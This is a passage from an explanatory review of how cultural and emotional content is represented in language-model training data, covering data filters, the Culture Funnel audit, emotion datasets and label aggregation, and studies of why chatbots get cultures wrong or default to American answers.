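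Newer filters score pages for quality. Typically, a language model rates a sample of pages for educational value from 0 to 5, and a smaller model learns to predict those ratings. The developer then runs the smaller model on the whole collection and keeps the pages with high scores. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for quality, toxicity or language, and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with White Americans. African American Language made up 0.03% of documents in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the version filtered for educational value, so its share fell by a factor of about 30. These percentages don't measure how much Black Americans write online, because many write in standard English.

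Part of the problem may be that such filters give higher scores for style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia could raise its educational score enough to pass the filter. A filter might therefore reject a woman's account of how her family mourns, written the way she talks, but accept an encyclopedia entry about the same kind of funeral.

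There is good evidence that filtering is less harmful than this suggests, at least for factual knowledge. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, built a filter that was about as Anglocentric as possible. They translated about five million pages from 100 languages into English, scored the translations with existing English classifiers, and trained a multilingual classifier to predict those scores from the original text. Language models trained on the top 10% of pages in each language did no worse on tests of regional and cultural knowledge.

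That result is compatible with the findings on dialect. The tests measured factual knowledge, and a filter can remove examples of how people talk while keeping facts about them. The only test on culture was easy, and the researchers used it only for their largest models. They also kept each language's share of the data fixed, so the filter could not favour English pages over Gujarati ones.

### The Culture Funnel audit

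The broadest audit covers several stages of training. Sahu and colleagues at Cohere Labs used a language model called Command A to label 5.6 million samples from ten datasets by subject, task, place and type of culture. The culture labels covered the four meanings described earlier (knowledge, preference, dynamics and bias), a general category for things like food, currency and translation, and "no culture".

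| Dataset | What it contains | Samples tagged | Marked as cultural |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Web text for pretraining | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Requests with example answers | 1.51 million | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference data | 61,900 | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning practice | 110,000 | 0.8% |
| Aya | Requests and answers written by an international community | 134,000 | 68.0% |
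| PRISM | Preference data from people in many countries | 8,010 | 50.3% |
| ShareLM | Real conversations with chatbots | 2.91 million | 23.9% |

Sahu and colleagues call the drop from the first row to the next three a "culture funnel" and attribute it mainly to subject matter. Mathematics makes up 42% of the Dolci samples and 89% of the OpenThoughts samples, but under 0.1% of the CulturaX samples. Few mathematics problems contain anything cultural.

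As a rough estimate from their figures, about 35% of CulturaX would be cultural if it had the same mix of subjects as Dolci. Subject matter would then account for a bit more than half of the fall from 65% to 12%. The rest comes from lower cultural shares within subjects. In the humanities and arts, for example, the cultural share is 88% in CulturaX, 49% in Dolci, 36% in UltraFeedback and 26% in OpenThoughts. In medicine, the shares are 30%, 6%, 5% and under 1%, in the same order.

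Much of the fall within subjects could come from the method. Sahu and colleagues gave Command A whole documents from the web but only the users' requests from the post-training data. A document of several thousand words is much more likely to mention a festival or a currency than a one-line request is. They reason that a good answer to a cultural request will be cultural too, which is fair, but the answer to a request with no cultural label can also depend on culture. "What should I write to my neighbour, whose father has just died?" names no country or custom, but a good reply depends on both.

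Other choices affected the numbers in different ways. The labelling rules counted translation as cultural, so about 95% of translation requests qualified. One request was for a title about a knight and a "Crescent King" in Brazilian Portuguese. The researchers also left code and tool use out of Dolci before sampling. If everything left untagged had no cultural content, the true share would be about 8%.

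The culture labels are also noisy. Agreement among human annotators was low, and Command A's agreement with their majority label ranged from an alpha of 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. That check used 100 requests per language, all from Aya, so it is weak evidence of how well Command A labels web pages or mathematics problems. Still, noise alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 65% versus 1%.

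The share of cultural content doesn't fall steadily from one training stage to the next either. Sahu and colleagues write that preference data has even less cultural content than instruction data, but UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, has a higher overall share than Dolci, an instruction dataset. UltraFeedback's share is lower in seven of the 11 subjects, including the humanities, but its overall share is higher because it has so little mathematics. With UltraFeedback's mix of subjects, Dolci's share would be about 20%, slightly above UltraFeedback's 18%.

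A fairer comparison is between the post-training data and ShareLM, because both consist of requests to a chatbot. About 24% of the real conversations in ShareLM were cultural, twice the share in Dolci, the post-training data. People who donate their conversations to researchers are hardly typical users, but this suggests that instruction data has about half the share of cultural requests found in real use, a much smaller gap than that between 65% and 12%. It is unclear how much this gap matters because, as Sahu and colleagues acknowledge, no one knows how much cultural data a model needs or how much of what it learned in pretraining it later forgets.

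### The long tail of places

A few places account for much of the cultural material, and many others hardly appear. India ranks first in both the CulturaX and Dolci datasets. Most of the other leading places in CulturaX are in Asia and Europe, and its top 50 includes only one country each from Africa, South America and North America. Adding languages to a dataset brought in new places, but the share of cultural content soon stopped rising.

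The ranking of places in CulturaX mostly reflects how the researchers sampled it. They took 100,000 English documents and 10,000 from each other language. English therefore makes up about 12% of the sample but over 40% of Common Crawl, so the 65% cultural share doesn't describe the text a model is trained on. India has many languages that could each contribute 10,000 documents, which probably helps explain why it ranks first. Spanish also contributed 10,000, but these were split among about 20 countries.

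The scarcity of South American content is partly real, though. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites a separate audit of text, speech and video datasets in which under 0.2% of the content came from South America.

The figures within each language are more useful, because the uneven sampling doesn't affect them. In Spanish, 32% of cultural texts are about Spain, which has about a tenth of native Spanish speakers, and 13% are about Mexico, which has about a quarter. Spain's representation ratio is around 3 and Mexico's is around 0.5. Portuguese texts match where the language's speakers live more closely, with 74% of cultural texts about Brazil and 11% about Portugal. But Angola and Mozambique, where millions of people speak Portuguese, have no larger a share than France, at 0.7%.

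In English text, the United States has the largest share, at 18%, followed by India at 8% and the United Kingdom at 4%. So the text covers many more places than its spelling suggests, although visitors could have written much of the text about India.

### Who ranks the answers?

The public knows little about the people who compare answers for preference data, but OpenAI described some of them in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company had hired about 40 contractors. Among those who answered an optional survey, Filipino and Bangladeshi were the most common nationalities, ahead of American. But OpenAI wrote the contractors' instructions, so their choices may reflect a San Francisco company's idea of a helpful answer more than opinion in the Philippines or Bangladesh. San Martín describes this stage of training as often grounded in North American norms.

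OpenAI wrote in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that most of the pretraining and alignment data was in English and that it had designed its safety measures mostly from a "US-centric point of view" (quoted in Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, 2024). The public datasets are similar. Nayeem and Rafiei found American forms in 81% of cases across preference, reward and safety data, compared with 76% across all the post-training data they examined.

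Sometimes a model, rather than a person, rates the answers, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback. Such ratings have no human raters whose nationality could be recorded, but they can still reflect any slant GPT-4 learned in training, and a model trained on them may learn the same slant.

PRISM, from 2024, tried to do better by recruiting 1,500 people from 75 countries, having them talk to 21 language models, and recording who they were and which answers they preferred. In one conversation, a British participant complained about Brexit. The researchers had asked for some conversations about values and controversial subjects, so the 50% cultural share in the table partly reflects their instructions. PRISM also has few conversations per country. Its roughly 8,000 conversations, most of them in English, average about 107 per country, and they are spread unevenly because the researchers recruited especially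 large samples in the United Kingdom and the United States.

A newer collection, Community Alignment (2025), covers fewer countries than PRISM but has far more data from each. It contains nearly 200,000 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, which is probably enough to study disagreement within each country. PRISM has enough data to do this for only a few countries. But Community Alignment includes no one from Africa or East Asia, so it cannot show how people in Taipei, for example, would like a chatbot to offer condolences.

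### What outsiders can't check

All of these audits cover public datasets. The leading developers don't publish the composition of their training data, as San Martín notes of ChatGPT and Claude. Deas and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-4o and Llama 3, so they chose several datasets that imitate commercial ones instead.

Public datasets are probably a reasonable guide to the web text used to train commercial models, since companies draw on much the same web. They are a weaker guide to post-training data, because companies write their own instructions, hire their own raters and may train on their own users' conversations. A commercial model's post-training data could therefore have much more cultural content than Dolci, or less. This makes the Culture Funnel audit least informative about commercial chatbots at the stages where it found the least cultural content. A company could resolve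 some of this uncertainty without releasing any text by publishing each language's share of the data at each stage and the countries its raters come from.

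## Whose feelings are in the data?

Most of a chatbot's ability to discuss feelings comes from training on ordinary text, but researchers have also built datasets to train software to recognise emotions and respond to them. The best-known ones are small and mostly in English, and they contain little grief or shame and few mixed feelings. Nobody appears to have counted how often such feelings come up in the far larger datasets used to train chatbots.

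### The main datasets

Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) collected short English comments from the discussion site Reddit for *GoEmotions* and asked people in India to mark the emotions each writer had expressed. The raters saw only the comment, not its author or the forum it came from.

Two other datasets contain conversations. *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) introduces EmpatheticDialogues, a set of conversations between pairs of American crowd workers. One worker chose an emotion word, described a time they had felt that way, and chatted about it with the other, who didn't see the word. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduces ESConv, a set of longer conversations intended to help someone in distress. The researchers trained crowd workers to explore a person's problem,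 comfort them and then suggest what to do.

ISEAR, the International Survey on Emotion Antecedents and Reactions, is much older. Psychologists asked students in 37 countries to describe situations in which they had felt particular emotions. According to *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (Turdubaeva and Lee, 2026), the dataset's reports come from 16 of those countries, translated into English.

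*BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes the newest of the five, a collection in 28 languages. Many of these languages, such as Hausa, Tatar and Emakhuwa, had little or no emotion data before.

| Dataset | Size | Who wrote the text | Who labelled the emotion | Emotion list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISEAR (1990s) | 7,666 reports | Nearly 3,000 students | The writer | Joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame, guilt |
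| EmpatheticDialogues (2018) | 24,850 conversations | 810 US crowd workers | The worker describing the situation | 32 emotions |
| GoEmotions (2020) | 58,009 comments | Reddit users | 82 native English speakers from India, three or five per comment | 27 emotions, or neutral |
| ESConv (2021) | 1,053 conversations | 854 crowd workers | The worker seeking help | Anxiety, depression, sadness, anger, fear, disgust, shame |
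| BRIGHTER (2025) | Nearly 100,000 texts | Mostly social media users and journalists | Fluent speakers, 2 to 30 per text | Joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise, disgust, or neutral |

In ISEAR, EmpatheticDialogues and ESConv, the person who had the feeling named it, while the labels in GoEmotions and BRIGHTER are other people's guesses. Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge this by defining BRIGHTER's labels as what most people would think the speaker felt.

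### What researchers use them for now

EmpatheticDialogues and ESConv used to be the main training datasets for supportive chatbots. *Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 146 studies published between 2020 and May 2024. The influential early systems were specialised models, often trained on one of these two datasets, while later researchers increasingly adapted general-purpose language models.

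Researchers now use the older datasets mostly for testing and comparison. *Emo Pillars* (2025) evaluates emotion classifiers on GoEmotions, though it notes that the dataset's raters often disagreed. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) uses GoEmotions and seven other labelled datasets to study how language models represent emotion. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) judges artificial counselling dialogues against ESConv, which it treats as the public example of real human support. It cautions that ESConv's supporters were trained crowd workers, who talk about themselves more than professional counsellors should. Turdubaeva and Lee still use ISEAR because newer datasets rarely record where the writers came from.

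Language models now do much of the writing and labelling of training data. *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2025) describes a set of 3,700 supportive conversations in which models played every role, including the person in distress. For *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025), a language model labelled each of 300,000 Reddit comments as neutral or as one of six emotions.

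People still supply preference data. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes 2,800 pairs of supportive replies written by GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, with each pair judged by three people. These judgments can teach a model which of two replies people prefer, but if both replies are wrong about a mourning custom, the preferred one will still be wrong.

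### Who wrote the texts, and who judged them

Demszky and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users are disproportionately young men and that GoEmotions doesn't represent the world's diversity. Their raters were from India, which adds a second culture. To defend this choice, they cite a study in which Indian and American English speakers judged emotions along largely the same dimensions. But that study used recordings of speech, and tone of voice may be easier to read across cultures than a sarcastic comment about American football.

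Crowd work can also give a few people a large influence over a dataset. The median worker on EmpatheticDialogues took part in eight conversations but the average was 61, so a small number of workers must account for much of the data.

ESConv covers a narrower range of comforting than its size suggests. Only 425 of the 5,449 applicants passed the training to become supporters, and the approval rules favoured conversations after which the help-seeker felt better. This selection is sensible for teaching a skill, but it removes many of the failures a model could learn from. The supporters also all learned the same method, which starts with questions, and questions make up 21% of their messages. Someone used to relatives who bring food without asking questions could find this approach intrusive.

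BRIGHTER covers far more of the world, but it often relies on very few annotators. At least 12 of its 28 languages had three annotators in total, compared with 122 for English. Three people labelled all 5,514 of the Swahili texts, although Swahili has tens of millions of speakers in several countries.

BRIGHTER's texts also come from different sources. The Yoruba texts are all news, the Algerian Arabic ones come from a translated French novel, and annotators invented most of the Hindi ones on request. The source affects which emotions appear. *Evaluating the Capabilities of Large Language Models for Multi-label Emotion Understanding* (2024) introduced a dataset in four Ethiopian languages, in which news headlines contained almost none of the basic emotions. If BRIGHTER's Yoruba texts look less emotional than its Indonesian ones, the reason could be that the Indonesian texts are social media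 posts.

### Emotion lists and translated labels

Raters can only choose emotions that are on the list they are given. For GoEmotions, Demszky and colleagues began with emotions that psychologists had identified in earlier research, then revised the list after two trial rounds. They added some that raters often suggested, such as pride and relief, and removed some that raters seldom chose or couldn't agree on, including "heartbroken" and "calmness", but kept "excitement". A classifier trained on GoEmotions can therefore label excitement but not calm, and cultures differ in how much they value each.

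Translating the list doesn't solve the problem. *CULEMO* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work noting that Tahitian has no direct word for sadness and Amharic no exact term for surprise. It is harder to notice when a language has an emotion word that the list lacks. Portuguese speakers, for example, use *saudade* for a fond longing for someone or something absent. BRIGHTER's Brazilian annotators could mark it as both joy and sadness, which is better than having to choose, but they would mark a mother crying happily at a wedding the same way. The argument that a short, shared list makes languages comparable is reasonable if users of the data remember what the list leaves out.

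Some developers save money by translating English texts with software and keeping the original emotion labels. The translation may lose the feeling, and even if it is perfect, the label may reflect how English speakers would react. If an American labels "My boss praised me in front of the whole office" as pride, the Japanese version will also be labeled pride, even if most Japanese readers would expect embarrassment.

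The evidence on the first problem is mixed. Belay and colleagues summarise studies in which emotion categories mostly survived translation from English into languages including Finnish and Hindi, and changes in the labels seemed to reflect how hard the task was. But a 2023 study found that about half of machine translations from English into Chinese did not adequately preserve the original emotion. Translation software has improved since, so this loss is probably smaller now, but better software would not address the second problem.

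Belay and colleagues translated 400 questions before anyone had labelled them. Most asked how someone would feel in a situation such as failing to tip a waiter. At least five people in each of six countries then chose an emotion. The majority answers of any two countries matched on at most 55% of questions. Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates reached that figure, as did Germany and the Emirates. Germany and India matched on only 29%, so by this measure German labels would have been wrong for India 71% of the time.

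Some of that disagreement is surely noise. For example, the majority answer in Germany was "neutral" when the situation was having your parents arrange your marriage without asking you, which is hard to believe of Germans in general. Measuring how often two groups of five Germans agree with each other would help check this.

Muhammad and colleagues also criticise translated emotion data, but they use some themselves. Their Emakhuwa texts are checked translations of the Mozambican Portuguese ones, and the two sets have identical reliability scores, which suggests that the labels were carried over from the Portuguese. The cultural distance is smaller than usual because both sets are for people in Mozambique.

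### What majority voting deletes

Raters often disagree, and most datasets combine their answers into one set of labels. Suppose five people read the message "They have hung white lanterns all along our street." Three choose joy because white lanterns are festive in their culture, and two choose sadness because the lanterns mean a funeral in theirs. What the model learns depends on how the dataset combines their answers.

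| Rule | Three joy, two sadness | Four joy, one sadness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (CuLEmo) | Joy | Joy |
| Keep any label that at least two raters chose (GoEmotions, for training) | Joy and sadness | Joy |
| Require two raters and an average intensity above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 3 (BRIGHTER) | Joy, and sadness if its two ratings add up to at least 3 | Joy |
| Keep every rating | 60% joy, 40% sadness | 80% joy, 20% sadness |

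Under BRIGHTER's rule, a reading shared by two of five raters is kept if at least one of them thinks the feeling is more than slight. A reading held by only one rater is lost under any rule that requires a second vote. CuLEmo holds a separate vote in each country, so raters in one country can't outvote those in another, but minorities within a country can still be outvoted.

Over a whole dataset, majority voting shrinks a minority's share of the labels. Suppose 20% of the available raters come from the funeral culture, each text goes to five raters at random, and everyone follows their own culture's reading. Sadness wins only if at least three of the five come from the funeral culture, and the probability of that is

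10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.06

So a reading shared by 20% of the raters becomes the label on only 6% of the texts, where it looks like a mistake. Hiring more raters per text usually improves quality, but here it makes the problem worse. With 15 raters, the figure falls to about 0.4%.

Voting is useful because many lone answers are mistakes. But a mistake and a minority reading look the same in the data unless it also records who the raters were. GoEmotions and BRIGHTER both include the individual ratings, which at least lets others try a different rule for combining them.

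### Grief, shame and other thin situations

Grief is the rarest emotion in GoEmotions. Demszky and colleagues report that admiration is 30 times as common, counting every comment for which at least one rater chose the label. *Cross Domain Emotion Recognition using Few Shot Knowledge Transfer* (2021) gives 5,512 comments for admiration and 96 for grief, a ratio of 57. The ratios probably differ because the second count leaves out labels chosen by a single rater. Raters agreed less about grief than about any other emotion, so requiring agreement removes a larger share of its labels.

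The conversation datasets don't have a label for grief. The closest label in EmpatheticDialogues is "devastated", which applies to 2.9% of training conversations. Help-seekers in ESConv had to choose one of five problems: ongoing depression, a job crisis, a breakup, trouble with friends or academic pressure. Someone whose mother had died would have had to pick one of these, so ESConv may include bereaved people, but the labels can't be used to count them.

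Shame is the emotion in 30 ESConv conversations (2.8%) and about 490 of the training conversations in EmpatheticDialogues (2.5%). GoEmotions includes it under embarrassment, and CuLEmo under guilt. ISEAR has much more, enough for Turdubaeva and Lee to draw 50 reports of shame from each of 15 countries. Its translated student reports from the 1990s may still be the best of these sources for comparing what makes people ashamed in different countries.

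Mixed feelings are scarce partly because of how researchers collect the data. EmpatheticDialogues and ESConv allow only one emotion label per conversation, so a man who feels both relieved and guilty when his father dies after a long illness must choose one. GoEmotions and BRIGHTER allow several labels, but 83% of GoEmotions comments and close to 80% of BRIGHTER's Hindi test texts have only one.

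People can also express distress as a bodily complaint, such as "My chest has felt heavy since the funeral." None of the five emotion lists has a category for this, so such complaints can't be counted from the labels. GoEmotions raters were told to choose "neutral" if they weren't sure of any emotion, and they could easily be unsure about a sentence on chest pain. The ISEAR students also described how they reacted to each event, and those answers would be a good place to look for bodily complaints.

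Newer training scenarios also have gaps. *RLVER* (2025) describes 500 scenarios for training a model in empathy, sorted into eight categories by what the speaker wants, such as advice, praise, a patient listener or agreement that they did nothing wrong. No category covers speakers who would rather not discuss their feelings, although hiding feelings is normal under many display rules.

### Supportive conversation in Japanese

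*I Understand How You Feel* (Pang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to avoid relying on English originals. It presents an English and Japanese dataset for studying emotional validation, which means telling people that their feelings make sense. The dataset combines the English EmpatheticDialogues and ESConv with an existing Japanese version of the first and a GPT-4.1 mini translation of the second. Bilingual annotators rated the translations 5.63 out of 7 on average, on criteria that included cultural appropriateness. But even a fluent translation keeps what the supporters in ESConv chose to say and when they chose to say it.

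Pang and colleagues found that English and Japanese emotional cues complemented each other. Their program for deciding when to validate a feeling scored 57.3 out of 100 with an English emotion recognition component, 56.9 with a Japanese one and 59.8 with both. This is weak evidence of a cultural difference, because the test contained both languages and each component was made for only one. The English component was trained on GoEmotions, so the judgements of 82 raters in India still affect a Japanese and English system in 2026.

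Where the researchers work doesn't explain why English is so common. Chinese institutions produced 54 of the 146 studies in Lee and colleagues' review, and American institutions produced 10, even though the review covered only papers in English. ESConv came largely from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

### No one has audited the emotions in training data

There appears to be no published equivalent of the Culture Funnel audit for emotion, in either pretraining or post-training data. The closest attempts cover only parts of the question.

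Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, ran an emotion classifier on 10 million web documents from RefinedWeb, a pretraining dataset. It labeled most of them neutral or happy, with a long tail of other emotions. The classifier, trained partly on GoEmotions, had no labels for grief or shame, so it couldn't have found either. The researchers were studying how a text's tone affects a model's reading comprehension, and didn't compare cultures.

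In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) scored about 13 million passages from Dolma, another pretraining dataset, on features of storytelling. One feature, scored from 1 to 5, was how central a character's emotions are. This measures how much a passage dwells on feelings, but not which feelings or whose. Dolma is also almost entirely in English.

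Other audits sort text by subject or format. Personal blogs, where people are likely to write about their own feelings, make up 22.9% of the web text in *Organize the Web* (2025). The filter behind FineWeb-Edu would reduce that share to 16.2%, while another popular filter would raise it to 26.0%. Filtering could remove a lot of emotional writing or none, and the share of blogs isn't enough to tell which.

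Without an audit of the training data, blaming emotional mistakes on missing data is guesswork. If a chatbot writes a poor condolence message in Gujarati, the scarcity of Gujarati text may seem relevant, but no one knows how much of that text is about mourning, how much of it mourners wrote themselves, or whether post-training included any Gujarati condolences. The cause is just as unclear in English, where the chatbot may have been trained on millions of condolences and acquired the fault later in training.

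## How does a gap in the text become a wrong answer?

A chatbot can get a culture wrong because its training text had too little about that culture, because it mistakes a name for an ordinary word, because it can't recall something it has learned, or because later training made it default to a different country. There is evidence for all four causes. Too little pretraining text seems to explain much of the missing knowledge, while post-training seems to explain many of the default assumptions. But most of the evidence comes from small open models, and much of it is correlational.

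### Too few examples to learn from

The most direct way to study missing knowledge is to trace a model's words back to its training text. Li, Goel and colleagues did this in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) for OLMo-7B, an early relative of Olmo 3 with searchable pretraining text. They gave the model openings such as "My neighbor is Korean. My neighbor is probably wearing" and sampled 300 completions for each of 110 cultures. The completions contained 2,370 different food terms and 1,002 different clothing terms.

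The researchers then looked for evidence that the model had learned to connect each term with the culture. For "kimono" and South Korea, the method works like this:

1. **Distance.** Find the documents that contain both "kimono" and "Korea" or "Korean", and measure how far apart the words are. OLMo-7B processes at most 2,048 tokens at a time in training, so it never sees words further apart than that together.
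2. **Signal-to-noise ratio.** Divide the document's mentions of Korea by its mentions of all other cultures, and take the logarithm to base 2. A page with six mentions of Japan and two of Korea scores 1.6 for Japan and −1.6 for Korea. A score of at least 0 makes the document count as evidence for the culture. A score between −1 and 0 is enough only if the term and the culture are within two sentences of each other.
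3. **Contribution score.** Calculate the share of all documents containing "kimono" that count as evidence for Korea.
4. **z-score.** Repeat this for every culture for which the model generated "kimono", and calculate how many standard deviations each culture's score is above the average. A z-score of at least 2.6 counts as a learned link.

Suppose the model generated "kimono" for 12 cultures. Of the documents containing the word, 40% count for Japan, 2% for South Korea and 1% for each of the other ten. Japan's z-score would be above 3 and South Korea's slightly below 0, so only Japan would have a learned link.

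The model learned to link "kimono" to Japan, but South Korea ranked second among the cultures for which it generated the word. Documents that mentioned kimonos and both countries tended to cover subjects such as Asian fashion, traditional clothing and weddings. The model may have learned to associate kimonos with traditional East Asian dress without learning enough about the hanbok, the Korean equivalent. Li and colleagues didn't test whether removing those documents would stop the error.

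| Type of term | Example | Share of different terms (food / clothing) | Share of responses (food / clothing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, generated for at least half of the cultures | Chicken, jeans | 4% / 11% | 79% / 91% |
| Learned link to the culture | Miso soup for Japan | 46% / 26% | 4% / under 1% |
| Borrowed from another culture | Kimono for South Korea | Included in the row above | 11% / 4% |
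| Loose version of a linked term | "Gown", from the Vietnamese *ao dai* | About 30% / 32% | 5% / 3% |
| Built from generic terms | Black t-shirt | 8% / 33% | Under 1% / under 1% |

Fewer than half of the terms had a learned link to any culture, and those that did rarely appeared in answers about the right one. The 46% and 26% are probably slight underestimates, because terms generated for six or seven cultures could never pass the test. It required a score 2.6 standard deviations above the average, which is impossible in a group that small. The researchers used a simpler rule only for terms generated for five or fewer cultures.

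Many of the generic answers are good, since a Korean neighbour is probably wearing jeans. The kimono is a clearer mistake, but some borrowed terms are fine. For example, the method links biryani to India, so it treats the dish as borrowed when the model generates it for Pakistan, where people also eat it.

Cultures mentioned in more training documents had more linked terms, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Linked terms made up 42% of the food responses for Mexico and none of those for Trinidad, and 65 of the 110 cultures had no linked clothing term. The model also tended to borrow from cultures that had a lot of training text, and it borrowed most for cultures that had little. Nearly all the generic clothing terms were at least 1,000 times as common in the training text as the linked ones.

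If scarce data caused the errors, we would expect roughly this pattern, but the method itself may produce some of the correlation because it counts a link as learned only where the text contains evidence for it. To check the method, Li and colleagues asked 257 people born in eight of the cultures and living in the United States which terms were typical of their culture. Their answers matched the method's results well for clothing and moderately for food.

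### Names that are also ordinary words

Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found that models do not do best on the most common names, so scarcity is not the whole problem. They compiled 58,086 Arab and Western names of people, places, dishes and the like in both Arabic and English, and placed them in short passages. In one test, a model had to pick out the name in a passage, such as that of a dish someone had cooked.

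In Arabic, Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, correctly identified 81% of Arab places and 96% of Western ones. In English, it identified about 99% of the Arab places and nearly all the Western ones. The gap in Arabic was almost as large for women's names, but there was almost none for dishes, and the model did slightly better with Arab drinks than with Western ones.

Across several models, accuracy was highest for names that occurred between 1,000 and 100,000 times in a large collection of web text. It was often lower for names that occurred fewer than ten times, as expected if scarcity causes errors. But it also fell for names that occurred more than a million times, especially in Arabic.

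Many of these very common names are also ordinary words. *Makloube*, a rice dish, also means "flipped". Lasagna has no second meaning in Arabic, so the models had less trouble with it. Among the 100 most common place names in each Arab country, models with about 70 billion parameters identified at most about 70% of the names with several meanings, but most of these models identified nearly 90% of the rest. Words from other languages written in the same script cause similar confusion. For example, the name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane is spelled like a Persian word for "weight".

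A word count can therefore hide a coverage gap. If a dataset contains *makloube* a million times, most of those uses could mean "flipped" and very few could refer to the dish. More Arabic text of the same kind probably wouldn't fix this, because it would mostly add more uses of the word to mean "flipped". Text that used the word for the dish would help more, and so might a larger model, since accuracy rose with model size for both kinds of place name.

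The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may contribute to wrong answers. It merges letters that often occur together, so common words become single tokens and rare ones stay in pieces. Naous and Xu found that models did worst on names the tokenizer kept whole, particularly those with several meanings. They suggest that when a single token stands for both a dish and the word "flipped", the two senses are hard to separate. They also found that models with very large Arabic vocabularies did worst on such names.

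Splitting the word might not help, because the dish and the adjective would still have identical pieces. The words a tokenizer keeps whole are also the most common ones, which probably have more everyday uses. The evidence that multiple meanings cause problems is stronger than the evidence that the tokenizer does.

Finding a name in a passage is a much narrower skill than knowing about the thing it names. Capital letters may make the task easier in English than in Arabic, which has none, but that difference can't explain why the same models recognised Western places so well in Arabic.

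### Failing to use what the model has learned

Sometimes a model has learned an association but can't produce it when asked. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) tested 18 open models on gods and other figures from ten mythologies. A typical task was to identify the supreme sky god in Finnish mythology. The models gave the expected name only 26% of the time on average, but chose it 67% of the time when given a list of ten.

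The researchers also trained a simple classifier to identify which mythology a name came from, using a model's internal activity as it processed the name. The classifier was right 79% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the models usually encode the culture but fail when generating the answer. However, a classifier that used only the letters in the names was right 60% of the time, so the internal activity may contain little information about mythology beyond what the spelling provides. The multiple-choice result is better evidence for the researchers' conclusion.

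But thin data can also make recall fail. People often recognise names they can't recall, especially names they have met only a few times, and a model could learn a rare name well enough to choose it but not well enough to produce it. The wrong answers look more like guesses than cases of a famous god replacing an obscure one. When a model failed on all five wordings of a question, its wrong answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. The answer key was also strict, listing Thor as the Norse sky god although Chelombitko and colleagues acknowledge that the chief sky god is Odin.

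In other cases the model can recall the right answer but assumes the wrong country. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* gives the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when the question specified Japan. Across seven models, scores were usually more than 10 percentage points higher on English questions that named the country than on local-language questions that didn't. Adding a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed much of the gap.

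The language of a question can help or hinder a model's recall. According to *The Masked Advantage*, models usually recall local knowledge better in the local language, once their weaker command of that language is taken into account.

### Which country does a chatbot assume?

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tested this with 1,320 questions about culture in each of 24 languages, 31,680 in all. None of the questions named a place, and the prompt told the model to choose one. Another language model then extracted the countries from each answer, with 98% accuracy on a sample the researchers checked by hand.

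About two-thirds of the answers referred to a country where the prompt's language is official. The last two columns of the table count mentions of Japan and the United States, excluding answers to prompts in those countries' official languages.

| Model | Share of answers about the language's own countries | Mentions of Japan | Mentions of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 811 | 944 |
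| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| Command R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3-Next | 71% | 1,861 | 483 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 |

Japan led in five models, the United States led in two, and they tied in Gemini. Altogether, Japan had about 13,300 mentions, the United States about 9,500, and India and China about 3,900 each. Leaving out English prompts doesn't explain Japan's lead, because Japan also led in English, by 2,893 mentions to 2,028.

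The instruction to choose a place may explain some of this. A model asked for an example of a traditional craft might name one from Japan because Japanese crafts are famous. It wouldn't necessarily answer a question about how to behave at a funeral as if the user were in Japan.

In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary use by asking 32 models factual questions in 12 languages, such as what the emergency phone number is, without telling them to choose a place. In languages other than English, the models gave the American answer in 50% of responses on average, though overlap with the correct local answers would explain only 26%. When asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, one model gave the date for the American constitution.

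Most of the American answers were less harmful than that. In 17.5% of responses the model gave a correct local answer and unnecessarily added the American one, and in 6.5% it replaced the local answer with the American one. The preference for the United States was also much weaker in questions about leisure and culture than in questions about government and infrastructure. That may be why Japan overtook it in the more cultural questions that Fernandez de Landa and colleagues used.

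### Did pretraining or post-training set the default?

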